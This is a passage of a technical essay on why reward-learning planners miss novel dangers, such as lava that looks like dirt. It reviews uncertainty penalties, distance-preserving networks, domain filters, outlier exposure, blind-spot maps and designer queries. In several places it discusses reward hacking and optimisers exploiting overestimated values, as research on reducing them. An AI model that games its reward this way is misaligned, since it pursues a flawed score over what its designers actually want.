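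Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data, shows how an optimiser can select unfamiliar actions because it overrates them. To estimate the value of a situation, the agent usually considers the action it rates highest in the next situation, even if the data never include that action. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, explain that one overestimated action can therefore raise the estimates for everything that leads to it. An agent acting in the real world would try the action and correct its mistake, but an offline agent cannot.

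They solve this by subtracting a penalty for novelty from the estimated value of each action. They first tried random network distillation, which uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each action and situation into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict these numbers from the recorded data. Its prediction error should be small for familiar actions and large for unfamiliar ones.

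On data from a simulated two-legged walker, however, the error was about the same for recorded actions as for random, shuffled or noisy ones. If the penalty had been no better at distinguishing recorded actions from unfamiliar ones, almost every unfamiliar action would have been undetected novelty.

Rezaeifar and colleagues replaced it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each action and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was mostly higher for the altered actions and grew with the amount of noise. The resulting agent averaged 50.3 on locomotion tasks, close to the 52.3 of the best earlier method in their comparison. On tasks with a simulated hand, it scored 42.6 and that method scored 40.3.

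Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the original test with a very different result: the random-network penalty separated recorded from altered actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. The published code for the earlier experiment made the second network two layers smaller than the first, which may have prevented it from learning even the familiar cases. Nikulin and colleagues couldn't confirm this because the earlier paper didn't list its exact settings.

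Yet an agent with the working penalty performed poorly. Its training gradually adjusts actions in the direction that improves their score, but these adjustments failed to bring the penalty down to the level of recorded actions. The agent could detect novelty but couldn't use the penalty to return to familiar behaviour. Nikulin and colleagues fixed this by changing how the random network combines the situation with the action. The agent then performed about as well as a method with an ensemble of up to 50 networks.

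They also found that making the second network larger than the random one could cause undetected novelty. The larger network sometimes learned to predict the random network's output for unfamiliar actions too, so those actions received a low penalty.

Both papers tested their penalties on randomly altered actions. An agent in training instead searches for actions with a high estimated value and a low penalty. Even if a penalty catches 99% of randomly altered actions, the agent could still choose from the remaining 1% if it overestimates their value.

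### Evidence that uncertainty penalties help

Uncertainty penalties and ensembles reduce over-optimisation in many tests. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work in which cautious ways of combining reward models reduced reward hacking. In Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems, replacing a single judge with the average of five reduced the overstatement of the selected answer by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139) and increased the share of selected answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points. Both gains came from averaging rather than from a penalty for disagreement.

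A much larger benefit appears in a 2026 test of a penalty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents on a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps. Each visit to a trap gave the agent a reward of 4, although the traps were bad by the true standard. Singha's method divides an action's estimated value $\mu$ by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

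$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative weights. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, compared with 274 times for the agent with this rule, or 93.6% fewer. Three other conservative methods, which don't use these measures of disagreement, didn't reduce the visits. Another comparison in the paper gives 141 and 10 visits for the same grid size, so the absolute numbers are unclear, but the reduction is similar.

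The agent also had to act on its uncertainty. In a separate comparison, an ordinary agent visited traps 16.2 times, and an agent that calculated both kinds of disagreement but didn't use them to discount rewards visited 13.5 times. Discounting only by disagreement among the value estimates reduced visits to 4, discounting only by disagreement among the annotators reduced them to 9, and using both reduced them to about zero.

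These results show that caution works when the danger produces disagreement, and Singha built that disagreement into the test. One simulated annotator rated the traps erratically, while another consistently rated them as moderately attractive. The agents also visited the traps during training, so the traps weren't new to them. Singha acknowledges that value estimates can agree on a misleading reward, and relies on disagreement among the annotators to signal the danger in such cases. That signal would also have been absent if every annotator had overrated the traps equally.

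The agent's caution also seems to have interfered with its task. It averaged 2.7 trap visits per episode, which would have left it with a reward of about 11 if it had always reached the goal. Its mean reward was only 1.23, which suggests that it seldom did. The formula has another weakness when estimated values are negative. An action with a value of −2 and a denominator of 2 scores −1, so uncertainty raises the score of a bad action. In a map like Lavaland, where most steps give a negative reward, this rule could steer the planner toward novelty it does detect.

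The percentage of failures that a penalty prevents depends on how many visible dangers the test contains. If a test has 90 visible dangers and 10 undetected ones, a penalty that removes all the visible ones prevents 90% of the failures. Adding 900 visible dangers raises this to 99%, although the same 10 undetected dangers remain.

Other recent methods assume that a reward model will be uncertain about unfamiliar answers, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) assumes this of the answers a language model produces as its training progresses. Its reward model gives each answer a range of plausible scores, with a guarantee about how often the range contains the right score. Such guarantees normally require new answers to come from the same distribution as the answers used to calibrate the range. Training changes that distribution, and if it also penalises wide ranges,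 it favours answers to which the reward model gives a narrow range of scores that are too high.

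## Which remedies restore the alarm, and what do they cost?

A remedy has to restore information that the planner lost, and the dangers it can reveal depend on where it restores that information. An engineer can stop the feature map from discarding differences, check for novelty in a second representation, train on examples of unfamiliar things, or bring in evidence from a person or another sensor. Each of these also makes the planner stop for some differences that don't matter. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on image classifiers, simple games and weather stations, so any judgment about how well they would work with a reward posterior is partly inference.

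### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

After feature collapse, lava and dirt share a representation. A bi-Lipschitz constraint counteracts this by limiting how much a network may shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write it as

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2),$$

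where $f$ is the feature map, $d_I$ is the distance between the inputs and $d_F$ is the distance between their features. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. The upper limit prevents small changes in the input, such as sensor noise, from causing large changes in the features.

Engineers usually approximate the constraint with residual layers, which turn an input $x$ into $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation limits how far the weights in $g$ can stretch any input. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c$, and $c$ is below 1, the whole layer multiplies them by between $1-c$ and $1+c$. This holds for every input, including lava that the network has never processed. But the factors multiply from layer to layer. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, the guarantee is only that a distance keeps at least about a thousandth of its size and grows no more than 58-fold.

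Mukhoti and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10 photographs. They detected novelty by measuring how densely the training examples filled the feature space around a new image. The AUROC was 0.979 for house numbers, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary network's uncertainty about the label and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. For photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data, the three results were 0.913, 0.894 and 0.921. The constrained network did about as well as the ensemble with much less computation. However, it also used a different detector from the ordinary network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the constraint.

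Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann tested the constraint more directly in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023). The constraint reduced feature collapse, but they credit most of the effect to the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue.

The constraint also made the networks worse at their main task when the inputs changed in harmless ways. For example, it keeps a network that reads black-and-white digits sensitive to colour, and accuracy fell when the digits were coloured. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task can introduce misleading correlations. A reward model under the same constraint might likewise become less reliable on red dirt because it stays sensitive to colour.

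Another difficulty is the choice of distance. Suppose a camera image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A wire across the track changes 100 of them by 0.5, which moves the image by $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5$. A cloud that darkens every pixel by 0.1 moves it by $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01} = 10$. A network that preserved these distances exactly would put the cloudy track twice as far from the training data as the track with the wire.

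Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, suspect this explains one of their results. They varied the strength of the constraint in several methods and found no strong link between that strength and how well the methods detected novelty or errors, so an engineer can't expect a better alarm just by tightening the constraint.

### Making the network reconstruct its input

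A reconstruction loss is meant to preserve information without requiring a choice of distance. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the original input from the representation $z$, and training penalises its errors along with those of the main prediction. If $z$ lost the colour of the ground, the decoder could not restore it.

In Charpentier and colleagues' tests, however, reconstruction did not prevent collapse. Some features that were irrelevant to the labels still disappeared completely, and the small improvements on digits did not carry over to CIFAR-100. This can happen with the thermometer that always reads zero in training, because the decoder can reproduce its reading by always outputting zero, even if $z$ doesn't contain the temperature. A reconstruction loss trains a network to keep what varies in the training data, so the network may discard the sign of a new danger if that sign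 never varied in training.

### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Even if the features of new situations stay distinct from those of familiar ones, distance from the training data may be a poor guide to whether the planner's answer is wrong. Postels and colleagues corrupted images with noise, blur and similar effects, then checked whether each method was more uncertain about the images it misclassified. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Mukhoti and colleagues' density measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for an ordinary network's uncertainty about the label and 0.850 for an ensemble.

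The results were worse in a driving simulator, where the task was to label every pixel and the shift consisted of rain and fading daylight. The density measure scored 0.467, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.854 for the ordinary network and 0.744 for a method with a reconstruction loss.

SNGP, a distance-preserving method, consistently did about as well as the ordinary network or better in these tests, scoring 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and 0.853 in the simulator. It puts a Gaussian process on top of the constrained features and takes its uncertainty from the predictions rather than from the density of the features. This uncertainty resembles a reward spread, so SNGP is probably the most promising of these designs for a planner. A planner that used the density measure instead would be cautious on every familiar road at dusk.

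Sensitive features still cannot help when the sensors give identical readings for lava and dirt, because the distance between the inputs is zero. A classifier that outputs only "dirt", "grass" or "target" also removes the difference, whatever network comes before it. Sensitive features also would not make a linear reward model cautious about the swamp, which already had its own features.

### A second representation for novelty

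An engineer can leave the reward model as it is and use a separate representation to detect novelty. Yang and colleagues do this with a method they call domain filtering. They first measure how far each new image is from the nearest training images, using the original features of DINOv2. An image counts as novel if its distance is above a threshold, which they set so that 99% of the training images fall below it. The remaining images go to an ordinary detector that uses the task network's features.

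The table shows the average FPR@95 over ten of their image collections; lower is better.

| Detector | New classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 features alone | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Nearest neighbours in the task network | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| The same, after the filter | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance in the task network | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| The same, after the filter | 60.0% | 11.8% |

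The filter greatly improves the nearest-neighbour detector on other domains without making it worse on new classes. The improvement is much smaller with Mahalanobis distance, although the same frozen features work almost perfectly on their own. Yang and colleagues prefer a filter to averaging the two detectors' scores, because each detector is poor where the other is good and would worsen the average.

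DINOv2's frozen features are worse than the task network's features at detecting new classes from the same domain, because DINOv2 didn't learn which differences within the domain matter for the task. Lava is such a class for a robot trained on photographs of outdoor terrain. The filter would reject an X-ray that reached the robot by mistake, but it isn't especially good at detecting lava.

To test whether the filter works only because DINOv2 has already learned from pictures like the test images, Yang and colleagues compared two medical domains that they consider unfamiliar to it. With slides of colon tissue as the training domain, the filter using DINOv2's frozen features accepted only 0.1% of chest X-rays. The result supports using broadly trained features for images, but it doesn't help a planner whose input is 50 unusual sensor readings for which no broadly trained network exists.

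The filter also depends on clean training data. Yang and colleagues left one collection out of the averages, a set of rock photographs that includes outliers such as a marble countertop. Accepting 99% of these photographs required a threshold of 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. With the nearest-neighbour detector as the second stage, the system accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. Lowering the share of accepted training images to 98% reduced this to 27.9% but raised the filter's false alarms from about 1% to 2%.

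### Why not estimate how probable each input is?

One possible remedy is to model the raw inputs instead of using a feature map. The model would learn how probable each camera image is and sound the alarm at improbable ones. Li and colleagues object that an input's probability under the training data doesn't determine whether it is novel, because that also depends on how probable it is among novel inputs, which the engineer doesn't know.

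In their example, familiar data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and novel data from one with a mean of 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, though novel values are much more likely to lie near 2, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the familiar mean very far below zero ranks every higher value as more novel, and its AUROC is about 0.921. Li and colleagues also found that making a model of real ImageNet features less accurate steadily improved its detection of novel images.

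### Looking for what the network left out

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis predicts that detectors miss novelties which leave all the familiar features in place, such as a wire across a dirt track. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to detect the addition itself. They use a type of network whose computation for any one input is equivalent to a single linear transformation. That transformation serves as an explanation, because it lines up with the parts of the image that contributed to the network's output. Whatever it doesn't cover counts as evidence of novelty:

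$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \cos\big(\text{explanation}, \text{input}\big).$$

They add this score to an ordinary one based on the distance to the two nearest training examples.

Small additions still barely raise the novelty score. Suppose the explanation covers the track perfectly and misses only the wire, whose part of the image vector is a tenth as long as the track's. The cosine is then $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, so the score is only 0.005. This can trigger an alarm only if ordinary tracks score even lower.

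Sivaprasad and Fritz report an average AUROC of 0.953 over eight image collections, compared with 0.938 for the next best method. But the eight results they list average only 0.946, which about halves the advantage. They also claim up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult tests. On manufactured products with small local defects, their method scored 0.893, while a specialised method that compares images patch by patch scored 0.991. The specialised method was poor at detecting whole objects of a new kind, scoring 0.672 on CIFAR-10.

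The engineer also has to choose the layer at which to compare the input with its explanation. Sivaprasad and Fritz used the raw pixels for small defects, a middle layer for objects that look very different from the training data, and a late layer for similar ones. They didn't tune the choice for each collection, but they needed to know which kind of novelty to expect.

Some information reaches the last layer and disappears only when the network computes its output. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls this the attenuation hypothesis. A classifier gives a feature a small weight for one class if the feature matters only for other classes. An unfamiliar object may activate that feature strongly, but the small weight almost removes it from that class's score.

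Rabinowitz and colleagues' method keeps two versions of the features, one before and one after multiplication by the class weights. It compares both with the averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by the normalised class score to get a new score. In one demonstration, they took 40 photographs of a known class and the unknown photographs that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average class scores were close, at 8.96 for the known photographs and 8.14 for the unknown ones, while the new scores were 0.647 and 0.369. They report statistically significant improvements across five network designs.

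The same loss can happen in a linear reward. Suppose dirt has the features (1, 0) and lava (1, 3), where the second feature is a glow. If training on other terrain has put the glow's weight at 0.01 ± 0.01, the glow adds only 0.03 to lava's value and about 0.03 to its spread. The planner would treat lava almost like dirt, even though the cosine between their feature vectors is only 0.32. A detector that compares the features before weighting would pick up the glow. It would not have helped with the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats, because that difference was already missing from the last layer.

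### Training on examples of novelty

An engineer can also try to teach the network what unfamiliar things look like. In outlier exposure, she adds a second collection of images to the training data and trains the classifier to be completely unsure about them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{error on familiar images} + \alpha \times \text{distance from an even split on outliers}.$$

For a reward planner, the equivalent would be to train the members of an ensemble to disagree about the outliers.

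Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 improved the detection of most collections of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they used as outliers. Training the classifier to be unsure about a wide range of images also made it less accurate on ordinary test images. On familiar objects with mild changes in appearance, its accuracy fell by over 10%.

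Another approach is to add a class for unknown things. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The extra class worked only for novelties like those examples. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

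This is a serious limitation for the designer who forgot about lava. If she had pictures of lava, she could give lava its own feature and a negative reward. Examples of other hazards help only if lava resembles them more than it resembles dirt. Li and colleagues consider an "unknown" class reasonable when the novelties share a structure, but point out that a self-driving car meets different novelties each time.

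Broader training data may be more useful than a list of hazards. Charpentier and colleagues tested a distance-preserving Gaussian process with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The average AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.902 when they pretrained its feature network on ImageNet instead of training it on CIFAR-100 alone. Some of this gain may have come from ImageNet pictures that resemble the supposedly novel test images.

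### Other sensors as witnesses

When the planner's own input contains no sign of the danger, the evidence has to come from another source. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) studied such a case in networks of weather stations. A rain gauge blocked by dust or debris reports zero. Zero is also the most common correct reading, so checking the gauge's own value on a given day can't reveal the blockage.

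Neighbouring stations can reveal a false zero. One method fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the rainfall at all stations and calculates how probable each reading is given the others. A zero becomes suspicious if it is raining at nearby stations, but a single wet day is weak evidence because rain can be very local, and a dry week provides almost none.

Checking a gauge against its neighbours fails when they share the same fault. A dust storm can block several gauges at once, and their zero readings then seem to confirm each other, like two terrain sensors that both read lava as the target. Existing methods detected isolated blockages well but struggled with large clusters. Tematelewo improved on them with methods that assess all the stations together instead of relying on each station's neighbours.

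### Blind-spot maps

A person can provide the outside signal if she has access to features that the agent lacks. Watching every step would take too much of her time, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect a limited amount of feedback and train a classifier to predict where the agent has blind spots. The resulting blind-spot map gives each simulator state a probability of being a blind spot, and the agent asks for help when that probability is above a threshold.

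They compared several kinds of feedback. With corrections, the oracle watches the agent act and interrupts unacceptable actions. With demonstrations, the oracle performs the task, and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. Such differences may be harmless, so in another version the oracle reviews each one afterwards.

Aliasing can give one simulator state conflicting labels, so an algorithm first estimates how reliable each kind of label is and combines the labels for each state. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then extends the predictions to states without feedback. Because blind spots are rare, training repeats examples of them to keep the classifier from labeling every state safe.

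The table gives the results for FlappyBird, in which the bird can't tell copper pipes from steel ones.

| Source of the map | Reward, strict oracle | Share of steps with a query | Reward, lenient oracle | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations with review | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
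| None, always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

Corrections prevented more than half the loss with a modest number of queries, but the bird still did far worse than when it always asked. The reviewed demonstrations from a lenient oracle were worse than no map. An expert approaching a copper pipe flies low from the start, so her demonstrations contain no states in which the bird is already too high. The review then marks the bird's early deviations as acceptable, so the bird flies up without asking and reaches states for which the map has no data.

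In the Catcher game, the maps were almost perfect when the oracle gave feedback on randomly chosen states. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real ones that are predicted, was 0.99 for new states with a strict oracle, but 0.46 with corrections. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that random feedback isn't realistic, because people don't normally judge an agent in states picked at random.

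All of this assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent has. Catcher met this assumption by design, because the agent registers position and the map could learn that blind spots are more likely on the side with the bad fruit. If bad fruit fell everywhere, the agent would have to ask about every fruit. If one street in a thousand has an ambulance and nothing the car registers helps predict which one, the car has to ask on all thousand streets. A map can reduce this number only if the car can recognise something that makes an ambulance more likely, such as a nearby hospital.

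The feedback also has to include examples of the danger. If a person supervises a robot only on dirt and grass, the robot gets no evidence about lava, so the map applies her approval of dirt and grass to anything with the same features.

### Asking the designer

A planner could simply ask its designer what she wants, as in Liampas's experiments. However, methods that choose their own questions usually look for answers that will tell them the most about the reward. If the planner asks whether the designer prefers route $A$ or route $B$, a standard model of her answer is

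$$P(A \text{ preferred} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\, w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B))\big)}.$$

If $A$ crosses dirt and $B$ crosses lava that looks like dirt, their features are equal and each answer has probability one half for every $w$. The planner therefore expects to learn nothing from the answer and never asks. It lacks the uncertainty that would prompt a query, which is the same uncertainty that would make it cautious.

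Even an answer that arrives by chance doesn't help, because every reward function gives it the same probability and Bayes' rule leaves the posterior unchanged. If the designer chose the dirt ten times in a row, the planner would treat the answers as coin flips that happened to agree. Such a run has a probability of about 0.1% under every hypothesis, so an engineer could notice it, but only if she monitored the answers separately.

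Queries can work if something other than the reward spread triggers them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the blind-spot map, and an engineer could also use a domain filter or random checks. Random checks need no information about the danger, but it takes about 3,000 independent checks to have a 95% chance of finding a danger that occurs in one situation out of a thousand. The query must also show the designer the real situation, because if it listed only feature counts, lava would look like dirt to her.

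The system then has to make use of the answer. Tematelewo developed a benchmark from photographs taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti, with new species, activities, combinations of the two, and conditions such as fog or night. Images arrive in batches of ten, and the system may request correct labels for a limited number of them. In many of the tests, a system designed for several kinds of novelty did better than one not designed for novelty. But the gains from learning the new cases as they arrived were disappointing, and the computing demands were far too high. A planner whose features cannot represent lava faces the same difficulty, because it cannot use the answer "avoid this" until it has some way to recognise lava.

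### The price of a more sensitive alarm

All these remedies make the planner react to more differences, including harmless ones. A detector set to the threshold used for FPR@95 rejects 5% of familiar inputs. If its errors were independent from cell to cell, a route across 20 cells of ordinary dirt would set off at least one false alarm 64% of the time. At the domain filter's rate of 1%, this would still happen 18% of the time.

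Whether a planner should act on such an alarm depends on how common and how harmful the danger is. In the earlier example, the short route is worth 14 if its six cells are all dirt and −84 if two of them are lava, while the detour is worth 10. The detour is better on average only if the chance of lava is above about 4%. Suppose one such route in 1,000 contains lava, and a detector raises an alarm on 97% of these routes and 5% of the safe ones. After an alarm, the chance of lava is only about 2%, so the planner would do better on average by ignoring it. If the detector raised an alarm on just 1% of the safe routes, the chance would be about 9% and the detour would be better.

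When each lava cell is worth −5,000, the planner should follow even the less accurate detector. To set the threshold well, the designer would need to know how common a terrain is and how much harm it does, but she knows neither for terrain she never thought of.

Better detection of differences can't prevent needless detours, because something new may be harmless. A distance-preserving network distinguishes red dirt from brown dirt just as it distinguishes lava from dirt, and either difference can raise the reward spread and send the robot on a detour. Li and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately design networks to ignore many changes, such as an object's position in a picture, and that people often want a system to handle noisy images or images from a different hospital's scanner rather than reject them. A planner that stops at every change loses this ability to generalise.

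Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms, but it delays detection. Tematelewo measured the delay for methods that missed at most 5% of the faults, using simulated blockages of two neighbouring rain gauges at the edge of a network in Kenya. If up to one alarm in five could be false, the fastest method took an average of 44 days to detect the blockage. With a limit of one in ten, it took 108 days, and no method met a limit of one in twenty. Operators of a weather network may accept such a delay before sending a technician, but a robot at the edge of the lava has to decide before its next step.
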